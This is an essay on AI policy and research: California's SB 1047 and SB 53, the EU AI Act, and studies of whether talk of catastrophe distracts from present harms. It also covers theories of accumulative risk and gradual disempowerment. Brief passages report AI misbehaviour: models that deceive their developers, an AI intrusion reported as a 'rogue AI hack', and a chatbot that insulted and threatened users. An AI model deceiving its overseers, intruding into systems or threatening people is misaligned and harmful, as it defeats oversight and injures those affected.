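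Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, wrote that he was concerned with engineered pathogens and attacks on the power grid, which would be "catastrophic (though not necessarily existential)", and denied that the bill was about existential risk. He noted that California's legislature usually considers proposals one at a time, whereas Congress often bundles them. The legislature had begun the session with more than 50 AI bills, and he listed nine on deepfakes, discrimination and similar harms. He added that some of the companies fighting SB 1047 were also fighting those bills.

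The nine bills allow a rough check on the distraction claim. Governor Gavin Newsom signed five, as well as other bills that did much the same as two more, on sexual deepfakes and child abuse images. The remaining two failed. One would have required labels on AI-generated content, and the other, AB 2930, was the main bill against discrimination. KQED's *How California lawmakers’ AI bills could set a new code of conduct* describes how AB 2930 failed. The bill would have made developers assess their systems' effects, and set a fine of $25,000 for each use of discriminatory AI. A senate committee cut it back to cover only employment, and its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, withdrew it. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had lobbied on the bill, and nearly 100 companies from other industries opposed it, including an insurer, a dating app and Pfizer.

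In the same article, Alex Hanna, Bender's co-author, argued that SB 1047 showed lawmakers paying too much attention to existential risk and too little to specific forms of discrimination. SB 1047 did get more publicity than the discrimination bill, AB 2930. But companies that wanted to keep using hiring and insurance software had their own reasons to oppose AB 2930, and would have opposed it even if nobody had raised catastrophic risks. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, which had lobbied for AB 2930, called the passage of SB 1047 important progress.

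Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and disagreed with anyone who saw no problem to solve. He objected that the bill selected models by their cost and size. He argued that a small, specialized model might be just as dangerous, and that the bill would burden a large model even when it performed "the most basic functions". He wanted rules to depend on whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

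That test suits present harms better than catastrophic ones. A program that decides who gets parole deserves scrutiny because of the job it does, even if the program is small. A general-purpose model that can explain how to make a pathogen is dangerous in any setting, even if its owner deployed it to answer customers' emails. Newsom's point about small models is sound, but it is a better reason to add rules for them than to have none for large ones.

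The same day, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) counted 17 AI bills that he had signed within a month. Several dealt with harms that critics of doomsday talk had been describing for years:

- SB 926 made it a crime to distribute realistic sexual images of an identifiable person without consent, where the distributor should know this will cause serious distress.
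- SB 1120 required health insurers that use AI to consider each patient's own medical circumstances, and barred them from letting software replace a health care provider's decision.
- AB 2013 made developers disclose information about their training data.
- AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content during certain periods.

SB 1120 addresses a problem similar to that of the elderly man in Harris's speech. Newsom also signed a bill requiring the state's emergency office to study AI threats to infrastructure, including those that could cause mass casualties. Overall, California did more in 2024 about present harms than about catastrophe, though it did not enact a general protection against discrimination.

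### What SB 53 enacted

Wiener tried again, and Newsom signed *California SB 53* (2025) exactly a year after the veto. The new law kept the earlier bill's threshold of 10^26 operations but dropped most of the duties that would have constrained developers.

| | **SB 1047 (vetoed 2024)** | **SB 53 (signed 2025)** |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety plan** | Written before training, with tests for critical harm | Published by developers with revenue above $500 million, who must follow it |
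| **Outside audit** | Every year | None; developers describe how they use outside assessors |
| **Shutdown** | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No requirement |
| **Release** | Forbidden if an unreasonable risk remains | Allowed, with a published transparency report |
| **Incidents** | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law protects employees who report serious dangers and lets the attorney general seek civil penalties (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributed the loss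 of SB 53's stronger safety and liability provisions to lobbying by technology companies.

Bauer-Kahan had also tried again with AB 1018, which would have required bias checks for systems used for jobs, loans and housing, and given people rights to correct and appeal automated decisions. She held it back on September 12, about two weeks before Newsom signed SB 53. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) reported that the industry's concerns had helped to stop it. In 2025 California passed the law about catastrophe and not the one about discrimination, as a critic could fairly point out. But the industry had weakened SB 53 as well as stalling AB 1018, and a law that mainly required a few rich companies to publish documents was always going to be easier to pass than one that applied to every employer and landlord using software.

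SB 53 requires a developer to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, although a separate category covers models that deceive their developers in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. In September 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that an intrusion by OpenAI's AI had fallen outside the law. Later that month Newsom ordered new safety plans that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He asked agencies to consider mandatory independent checks, auditors stationed inside companies, shutdown mechanisms and wider incident reporting (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). The state released its next steps in November. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier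 AI, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

### Paris and Brussels

Between the veto and SB 53, world leaders largely stopped talking about catastrophe. After the Bletchley summit and a smaller one in Seoul, France hosted the next major summit in Paris in February 2025 and named it the AI Action Summit. President Emmanuel Macron used it to promote €109 billion of investment in AI in France. US Vice President JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

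Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) called the move away from existential risk "all to the good", because resources were limited and other AI risks were more urgent. Part of its case was that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at a technician's level. Agents now do a growing share of the leading companies' research, so that part no longer holds. The argument from limited resources assumes that effort diverted from preventing catastrophe would go to present harms.

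The declaration that about 60 countries signed at the Paris summit in February 2025 discussed jobs, AI's energy use and market concentration, but it was not binding, and the United States and Britain refused to sign it. Meanwhile, governments were retreating from binding measures on present harms. In January President Donald Trump had revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which dealt with discrimination as well as dangerous capabilities. During the summit the European Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed directive to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. A few days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias. A year earlier the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee had asked the institute to develop ways of finding and reducing societal harms, notably discrimination.

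If concern about catastrophe had been crowding out concern about present harms, present harms should have received more attention when leaders lost interest in catastrophe. Instead, in early 2025 leaders gave both less attention as they focused on growth and competition, and Britain dropped its focus on bias while continuing work on severe security risks. This one episode can't show that the two concerns never compete, especially since a change of government in Washington altered so much at once. Counts of news coverage and public concern offer a more direct test of whether they do.

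The EU's AI Act covers both kinds of danger. Companies that sell systems for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applicants, setting credit scores or deciding on benefits, must check the quality of their data, keep records and allow for human oversight. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them for large-scale dangers and report serious incidents. A model falls into this second group by default if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

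The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. Most duties on high-risk uses were due to start on the same day, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. It said the technical standards were not ready, and presented the change as a way to make Europe more competitive. The proposal would delay the duties closest to the harms in the Bletchley letter, but not those on the most capable models, which had already begun.

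### Which remedies serve both aims

Brauner and Chan had argued that present harms and the risk of extinction share causes, and therefore some remedies. One cause is that nobody knows how to design AI systems that reliably behave as intended, and another is competitive pressure combined with weak accountability. Microsoft rushed out a chatbot that insulted and threatened its users, and the Dutch tax authority replaced human judgment with software to save effort. The same pressures could lead a company to release something far more dangerous before testing it properly. They wanted outside audits, human oversight and public control of computing power. They also wanted companies to shift spending from making AI smarter to making it safe, and governments to pay for research outside industry.

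Incident reporting and liability, which are not among their four proposals, also belong in the comparison.

| **Measure** | **Use against present harms** | **Use against catastrophe** |
|---|---|---|
| **Incident reporting** | Reveals repeated errors, such as wrongful arrests | Reveals near misses before a larger failure |
| **Outside testing** | Finds faults that a company missed or hid | Finds dangerous abilities before release |
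| **Liability** | Compensates victims and makes carelessness expensive | Discourages carelessness, up to what a company can pay |
| **Bias audits** | Find unequal error rates between groups | Little |
| **Compute thresholds** | Little, since harmful programs are often small | Pick out the models most likely to have new abilities |

Incident reporting can help with both present harms and catastrophic risks, but only if the law defines an incident broadly enough. SB 53 does not require a report when face-recognition software leads to a wrongful arrest, because the software is not a frontier model and the harm is too small. A lower threshold would bring in many more reports, and officials would need staff to read them. Outside testing could rarely use the same experts for both kinds of risk, because an auditor who compares a hiring program's decisions about men and women needs different skills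 from a biologist who checks whether a chatbot can help make a virus. Both kinds of testing could still follow the same rules on access and independence, so that companies can't choose what an auditor sees.

Liability works best for harms that a company can afford to pay for. Suppose a company worth $100 billion releases a model with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion (1% of $10 trillion), but the company can't pay more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $1 billion (1% of $100 billion). And no court could award damages after extinction. A lawsuit can be enough for ordinary harms, as it was for the Detroit police, but for the largest ones governments also need rules that apply before anything goes wrong.

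A government with enough money and staff can have both bias audits and compute thresholds. In practice, few people can test AI systems, so an agency has to decide what they will work on. Britain made such a decision when it removed bias from its institute's remit. That decision would have done less damage if the government had given another body the work and a budget for it.

A harder conflict is over whether developers should publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which let others run and modify it. Lofgren defended publication because small companies rely on such models. Publication also makes it easier for outsiders to look for bias. The Lords committee noted that keeping weights private gives developers more control but risks concentrating power in a few companies, one of the dangers that critics of doomsday talk care about most. But Google DeepMind told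 the committee that publication cannot be reversed and that people can remove the safeguards from a published model. A government can't have both openness and control with a model that could help someone make a pandemic virus, but the case for publishing is much stronger when outside testers have found that a model is far from having that ability.

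## Whether talk of catastrophe draws attention from present harms

Leaders paid less attention to both kinds of danger in early 2025, but that is only one episode. Attention also takes several forms that can change independently. Talk of catastrophe could distract newspapers from present harms without distracting legislatures, so the claim needs a separate test for each.

| | **What a loss would look like** |
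|---|---|
| **Public concern** | People who hear about extinction worry less about bias, fraud or lost jobs |
| **Press coverage** | Editors run fewer stories on present harms than they otherwise would have |
| **Research money** | Funders or researchers give up work on present harms for work on catastrophe |
| **Legislative time** | A bill on present harms dies because a bill on catastrophe used up the committee's time |

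Whether talk of catastrophe draws attention from present harms is hard to establish, mostly because we don't know how much attention those harms would otherwise have received. Suppose, with invented figures, that a newspaper prints 100 stories about AI in one year, 40 of them on present harms, and 300 the next year, 90 of them on present harms. The share has fallen from 40% to 30%, while the number has more than doubled. A critic of catastrophe talk can cite the share, and a defender can cite the number. But we can't tell from either figure whether the paper would have printed 120 stories on present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction.

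### The premises

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument with two premises, and they dispute both. The first is that talk of existential risk has the four supposed effects. The second is that if it has those effects, it distracts from real harms.

They accept that investment boomed, with funding for generative AI rising nearly eightfold from its 2022 level to $25.2 billion. But they think the release of ChatGPT explains both the money and the alarm, and they add that the money could pay for work on either kind of harm. On who dominates policy debates, they note that academics and others with nothing to sell also signed the extinction statement. Governments have long listened to tobacco and energy executives who play down risks, so executives evidently don't need to talk about extinction to be heard.

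Swoboda and colleagues' reply about how companies frame discussion is weaker. They cite Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who in February 2024 called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable". They also cite whistleblowers who alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to keep staff from warning regulators about safety. But an apology for an embarrassing product is little evidence of what a company tells legislators, and a company could silence its staff about today's risks while its executives discussed distant ones. Their stronger point is that frightening the public is a risky way to avoid regulation, because frightened voters tend to ask for more of it.

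On legislation, they point to Newsom's record in 2024 and Biden's executive order, which show that politicians can deal with present harms while people are talking about extinction. The examples can't show how much more politicians would have done without that talk.

Swoboda and colleagues dispute the second premise, arguing that attention and money are not always zero-sum. They concede some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about bias might pay to clean up a model's training data, while someone worried about existential risk might consider that useless.

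The distraction claim holds if even one of the four effects draws effort away from present harms. For several of the links, Swoboda and colleagues show only that nobody has produced evidence, which is a fair objection to people who assert the claim confidently but doesn't refute it.

### An experiment with headlines

The best evidence on public concern comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

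Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided the participants into groups. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a short opening text. A second read five about immediate risks, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The headlines came from real articles, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

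Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first and third experiments, they rated AI's *capability* of causing each. In the second and third, they rated the *likelihood* of each within ten years and its *impact* if it happened. The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the average rating. Bold marks results that remain statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The correction is needed because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5% threshold three or four would look significant by chance if the headlines had no effect.

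| | **First experiment** | **Second** | **Third** |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks (1 to 5) | **+0.28** | not asked | **+0.25** |
| Capability, immediate risks (1 to 5) | **+0.18** | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact, immediate risks (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If talk of catastrophe drew public concern away from present harms, the lower three rows would contain negative numbers. Only one figure is negative, and the results that remain significant after the correction are all increases. In the first experiment, reading about extinction made people slightly more inclined to think AI could cause immediate harm.

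In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that only just missed significance after the correction. The third experiment was larger and found no such drop, but it was not an exact repeat. It left out Britons, and it asked participants to rate all the statements about each kind of outcome, whereas those in the second had rated one statement of each kind, picked at random. The drop was probably due to chance, but nobody has checked it again in Britain.

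Whatever they had read, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is strange if existential harm means the end of humanity. This suggests that the impact scale is a poor guide to how people would choose between the two.

A related problem is that ratings don't force people to choose between dangers. A respondent can give every danger a nine, whereas an editor with one front page has to pick one. The first two experiments did include rankings, which force a choice, but Hoes and Gilardi's published test of distraction uses the ratings. They also measured the effect of five headlines read once, in a single survey. Years of coverage might have a larger effect, or people might get used to it. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than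 Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes stated the conclusion more modestly than the paper's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

### Worry and attention

Climate researchers have studied a similar question for longer. The "finite pool of worry" hypothesis holds that people have a limited capacity for worry, so worrying more about one threat makes them worry less about others. The main evidence for it came from the recession that began in 2008, when people expressed more doubt that climate change was real or serious.

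The pandemic was a much harsher test. For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (2021), Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020, after three months of lockdown. Answers to three of four questions about how serious climate change was did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", the average fell by a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

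Evensen and colleagues also examined about 124 million tweets sent from Britain. The share containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020. People tweeted less about climate change even though they still worried about it.

Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found the same split in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about it did not. They concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention but little evidence for a finite pool of worry. However, *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people, reports mixed results, with some studies finding that worry about climate change fell during armed conflicts. Evensen and colleagues also allow that climate protests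 and Australia's wildfires, which occurred between their two surveys, may have offset an effect of the pandemic.

If AI resembles climate change in this respect, Hoes and Gilardi tested the version of the claim least likely to be true, that talk of catastrophe makes people worry less about present harms. Critics of doomsday talk have mostly complained that it takes attention away from those harms in newspapers and among officials, and people can stay worried about a harm that nobody is discussing. The comparison is imperfect because a virus and a warming climate are separate subjects, whereas a reporter who covers AI may mention bias and extinction in the same article.

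### What newspapers print

Several researchers have counted how often the press mentions different dangers of AI. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, a period that includes the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. They used the language model GPT-4o to find 16,312 articles that described negative effects of AI and to sort those effects into categories.

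Existential risks appeared in 7.24% of the articles. Societal risks, chiefly economic harm and political deception, appeared in 50.6%, and legal and rights-related risks in 32.9%. Some articles covered more than one category. Discrimination and bias alone appeared in 13.0%, nearly twice the share that mentioned existential risks. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% versus 6.8%).

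These figures limit how much existential risk could have displaced coverage of other harms. About 1,180 articles mentioned existential risk. If each had replaced an article about some other harm, the other harms would have lost about one article in fourteen. But the count gives a front-page story and a paragraph on page 20 equal weight, so it could miss a loss of prominence. It also omits about three quarters of the articles Allaham and colleagues wanted, which they could not download, mostly because of paywalls and dead links. In a test, GPT-4o put about 15% of the effects into a plainly wrong category.

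Not every present harm received much coverage. Environmental damage appeared in only 1.86% of the articles, about a quarter as many as existential risk. People who care mainly about data centers' use of water and power could reasonably have felt ignored in those years, but the much larger number of stories about jobs and elections would explain that at least as well as the stories about extinction.

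In a companion study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) sorted 12,385 articles from six countries by a different scheme. In the United States, 20.2% covered discrimination and toxic content, and 20.0% covered failures of AI safety. The safety category includes both chatbots with weak guardrails and the end of civilization, so these figures can't be used to compare coverage of present harms with coverage of catastrophe. Left-leaning outlets wrote more about weak guardrails, while right-leaning outlets wrote more about extinction.

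"Discrimination" included an equally wide range of stories. Right-leaning American outlets covered it more than left-leaning ones (36.1% to 24.9%), but many of their stories were about chatbots biased against conservatives. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of color, and on a woman who was eight months pregnant when police wrongly arrested her after a face-recognition error. An editor can therefore run many stories about "AI bias" and still neglect the people Crawford, Bender and Hanna had in mind.

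*Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a more recent study of three leading US dailies, similarly found that their coverage stressed everyday uses and current effects over speculative futures. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, runs a monitor that gathers news reports of AI incidents and hazards, and by December 2026 it listed about 19,500. The OECD says incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news, much as in the invented newspaper above. More news about products, investment and elections could explain the fall as easily as more news about extinction. The total is also not a count of harm already done, because some entries are warnings, including one from December about advanced AI causing a global collapse in asset prices.

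The monitor is more useful for comparing one present harm with another. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes and finds that some gain coverage while others come and go or decline. Present harms also compete with one another for coverage, and a new scandal about child safety could displace coverage of an older one about privacy.

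### Searches, grants and bills

Swoboda and colleagues' discussion of money and policy relies heavily on a comparison Erich Grunewald made in late 2023. Grunewald, who works in AI governance and describes himself as closer to the people worried about catastrophe, asked how attention to present harms had changed since that spring's warnings.

Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" had gone up. So had searches for several critics of doomsday talk and the organizations they worked for, though searches for a few, including Bender, had fallen slightly. Foundations were still funding work on present harms. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $1.33 million over three years, up from a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021. It also renewed its support for Gebru's institute at a higher annual rate. Members of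 Congress had introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy. Grunewald counted the Bletchley summit as some evidence that talk of catastrophe does draw attention from present harms, because three of its four discussions of risk dealt with subjects related to extinction.

None of this shows what caused what. ChatGPT made people curious about everything to do with AI, so searches for bias could have risen even if talk of extinction drew some attention away from it. Grunewald tried to correct for this with a statistical model in which general interest in AI drives searches for both extinction and present harms. In the model, more searches for existential risk went with somewhat fewer for copyright and somewhat more for the Algorithmic Justice League, and for most other topics the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. But the model assumes that no other hidden cause affects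 both kinds of search, which Grunewald acknowledged is not true, and most searches for "copyright" have nothing to do with AI.

The grants are also weak evidence because foundations can take many months to decide, so a grant made in August 2023 may reflect priorities from before the pause letter. The comparison makes a sudden collapse in support for work on present harms unlikely, but a slow decline over several years would not have shown up yet. A full count of grants up to 2026 would be far more informative.

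Grunewald also came to think that arguing about distraction distracts from the question of how large the risks are. This is partly right. If the chance of catastrophe is negligible, any money spent on preventing it is wasted, whether or not that money would have gone to fighting bias. If the chance is substantial, moving some effort towards prevention may be justified. But the size of the risk isn't the only consideration, since a victim of wrongful arrest has a claim on the police department's time however likely an AI takeover is.

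### Two research communities

Research on AI's dangers has developed in two largely separate fields. AI ethics studies issues such as fairness and accountability in systems already in use, and AI safety studies how to keep capable systems under control. If safety were drawing attention away from ethics, one might expect ethics researchers to publish less.

Talk of catastrophe doesn't appear to draw attention from present harms. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched more than 100,000 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept 6,442 on AI safety or ethics. They classed 2,959 as purely ethics, 2,874 as purely safety and 609 as mixed. Ethics therefore had about as many papers as safety, although two of the twelve conferences specialize in ethics, which favors that side, and paper counts don't measure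 funding.

Roytburg and Miller mainly studied who works with whom, and found that 83.1% of collaborations were between researchers from the same camp, safety or ethics. Within five steps, a chain of co-authors connected 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each camp, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random.

Roytburg and Miller describe the links between the fields as fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two. But the figure is 52.9% even in the shuffled network, so most of the concentration arises because a few people in any field write papers with many others. Their own classification also suggests that the two camps are not closed, since 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields.

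Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined how AI ethics and AI safety papers treat the other field. They found that 95.4% did not engage with it. Of the 163 that did, 72 acknowledged the other field but largely talked past it, 59 tried to connect the two critically, and 32 were openly hostile. The dispute seen in opinion pages is therefore rare in the research literature. Hostility was more common in ethics papers, as Häggström had observed of the public dispute, and attempts to build connections were more common in safety papers.

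This kind of separation doesn't show that one field takes resources from the other. If anything, two fields with different staff, conferences and funders have fewer resources to compete for than two groups in one department. The separation is more likely to lead to duplicated work, or to keep an auditor of hiring software from hearing about a useful method for looking inside a model.

Harm to people may go unstudied for reasons other than concern about extinction. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers from both fields and interviewed 17 of them for *Studying People to Study AI*. Most agreed that studies with human participants produce valuable evidence, but technical researchers valued such studies less and worked with other disciplines less often. The main obstacles were time, money and finding participants. A team can run a benchmark on a model in an afternoon, but finding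 out how a chatbot affects lonely teenagers may take a year. Most respondents had attended a conference meant to bring the fields together, so the wider research community may be more divided than the survey suggests.

### Officials, funders and guest lists

The studies so far deal with large numbers of people or papers, but a few individuals can set an agenda. A survey of 10,800 people would not detect one minister giving a new institute a narrow remit after reading a frightening briefing, or two program officers at a foundation changing their minds. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as humanlike, likewise notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individual minds but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review also cites Domínguez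 Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

Who gets invited to speak is also an open question. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* concludes from research on the press that industry sources tend to lead coverage of AI, and that reporters often accept their claims at face value. This supports the complaint, made by Nature's editors in 2023, that companies have too much say, but it applies to cheerful predictions as much as to frightening ones. Reporters who rely on executives for every story will neglect workers and claimants even if the executives never mention extinction.

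These influences are harder to measure than headlines, but researchers could compare witness lists, ministers' published meetings and the terms of grants before and after the spring of 2023. They could also ask officials which proposals they had dropped, and why. The strongest evidence for distraction would be a dated document showing that someone with a budget gave up a project on present harms to fund one on catastrophe.

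*Humanity in the Age of AI* cites Meredith Whittaker, who runs the messaging service Signal, and the scholar Shoshana Zuboff, who both argued during 2025 that talk of a superintelligent takeover hides the concentration of economic and computing power in a few companies. This version of the claim has hardly been tested. Allaham and colleagues had a category for such risks in their 27-country study, but left it out of the results because GPT-4o was too poor at recognizing it. The study, which is the largest count of AI risks in the news, therefore doesn't show whether concentrated power received more or less coverage than extinction.

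Hardly anyone has studied the opposite possibility, that stressing present harms reduces concern about catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi's data could help, because one of their groups read only about immediate risks, but their article concentrates on the effects of the existential headlines. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want the public more involved in governing AI, tested messages and reported that concern about AI rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. They wrote that warnings of extinction had not produced lasting mobilization. Someone who fears an AI takeover might therefore win more support for regulating AI by talking about unemployment. Those supporters might later back measures against a takeover, or they might feel that the problem was solved once their jobs were safe.

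## Whether small harms can add up to catastrophe

People arguing over distraction treat present harms and catastrophe as separate problems that compete for attention. The two would compete much less if enough present harm could itself cause a catastrophe, because work against fraud or surveillance would then also reduce existential risk. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* claims that damage from models already available could grow much larger, but doesn't explain how. Christiano and Critch had already offered explanations, but theirs required AI far more capable than any in use at the time. Two later papers, one by Kasirzadeh and one by Kulveit and colleagues, describe the steps in more detail.

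### How harms might accumulate

Kasirzadeh uses *accumulative risk* to mean existential risk from many smaller AI harms that weaken society until some shock causes a collapse. Her paper circulated in 2024 and appeared in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025. She contrasts accumulative risk with the "decisive" catastrophe of the paperclip story, in which a single superintelligence that can reach every part of society causes all the harm.

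Her method is systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complicated whole affect one another. Engineers and economists use it to follow failures through power grids and banks. It divides the process into four stages:

1. **Perturbation.** Something small goes wrong, such as a bug in one AI model.
2. **Spread.** The fault reaches other systems that rely on that model or share its training data.
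3. **Amplification.** Each system that builds on the faulty output enlarges the error, or the effects return to where they began and go round again.
4. **Threshold.** The whole changes abruptly, as a glass under growing pressure holds and then shatters.

Amplification can happen in politics as well as in software. In one of Kasirzadeh's examples, a government increases surveillance of its citizens, they resist, and it responds with more surveillance, weakening democratic institutions each time.

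She illustrates the hypothesis with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc, each with its own technology and finance. Fake videos and personalized propaganda are so common that reasoned public debate is almost impossible. Criminals use hacked smart refrigerators and mirrors to attack power grids and phone networks. People keep their objections to themselves because governments watch everybody.

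Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Financial markets, which automated trading had already made unstable, collapse. People riot, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Small faults in the AI systems that hospitals and communication networks use become large ones because conditions have changed so much. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into wider wars.

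This story is most convincing in its claim that each harm removes the remedy for another. A society can get through a long blackout if people trust official advice, but widespread distrust, which is manageable while the power stays on, takes that remedy away. An inspector who examined the power grid and the news media separately could find both in tolerable condition and miss the danger of their failing together.

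The beginning and end of the collapse are less convincing. The hypothesis is that a modest disturbance can bring down a weakened society, but the collapse in the story begins with a coordinated attack on the grids of three continents, which would do enormous damage even to a healthy one. The story ends with governments overwhelmed and wars spreading, without showing why the survivors could never rebuild. Past collapses did not end humanity, but Kasirzadeh, like Liu and colleagues, thinks a more connected world is different, and she cites COVID-19 as an example. The pandemic does show how fast a shock can travel, but most economies and supply chains recovered, so it is also evidence of resilience.

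### Institutions that need people

The society in Kasirzadeh's story visibly breaks down. The one that Kulveit and colleagues describe might look richer and better run than ever.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do. Their answer has two parts. People steer these institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The institutions also can't function without people, so any that neglected human needs too badly would eventually fail. Kulveit and colleagues think it is easy to overlook how much depends on institutions needing people, because nobody has lived in a world where they don't.

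You can buy a cup of coffee because companies pay farmers, drivers and baristas to provide it, and you can afford it because somebody pays you for your work. Consumer spending accounts for about 70% of US economic output, and for more than a century about 60% of output has gone to pay for labor. If AI did nearly all work better and more cheaply, that money would stop going to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. A company that kept its staff out of loyalty would lose business to competitors that used AI. Young people might also stop training for jobs they expected to disappear, which would make automating those jobs more urgent.

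This could end in two ways. In *relative disempowerment*, people live comfortably on investments or state payments while most economic activity serves purposes they neither choose nor understand. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

The argument about culture is more speculative. Some ideas spread even though they harm the people who hold them, but an idea that ruined its followers has usually died out with them. If AI systems wrote, recommended and read most of what circulates, such an idea could survive without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give an early and mostly harmless example in "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in the training data of later models,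 and people could then get unrelated models to behave like Sydney with a few lines of instruction. But Sydney spread because people found it fascinating, so the episode doesn't yet show that a culture can sustain itself without people.

Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Historians and political scientists have argued that this need pushed rulers to build schools and extend the vote. *Rentier states*, which live largely on oil or similar income, need less from their citizens and can more easily ignore them. The same might be true of a government that lived on taxes from AI companies. If its police and soldiers were also automated, it wouldn't have to worry about them refusing an order to fire on a crowd.

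The comparison with oil states supports only a tendency, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Politicians also court retired people, who do little paid work. A defender of the argument could reply that retired people live in countries where most voters still work, and that nobody has seen how elections go when hardly anyone works.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using a healthy institution to rescue a failing one can weaken the healthy one. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to give everyone an income. People can buy food again, but they now depend on a state that no longer depends on them, so they have less to bargain with if it turns against them. If the state also suppresses AI-made propaganda, it gains power over what its citizens may read. Giving voters more direct control would protect them from officials, but it would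 leave the state more exposed to anyone who can manipulate voters. Companies that profit from automation can also spend their money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades.

Even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, people could still lose control of the systems as a whole. Technical work on misalignment would therefore not be enough to prevent this loss of control.

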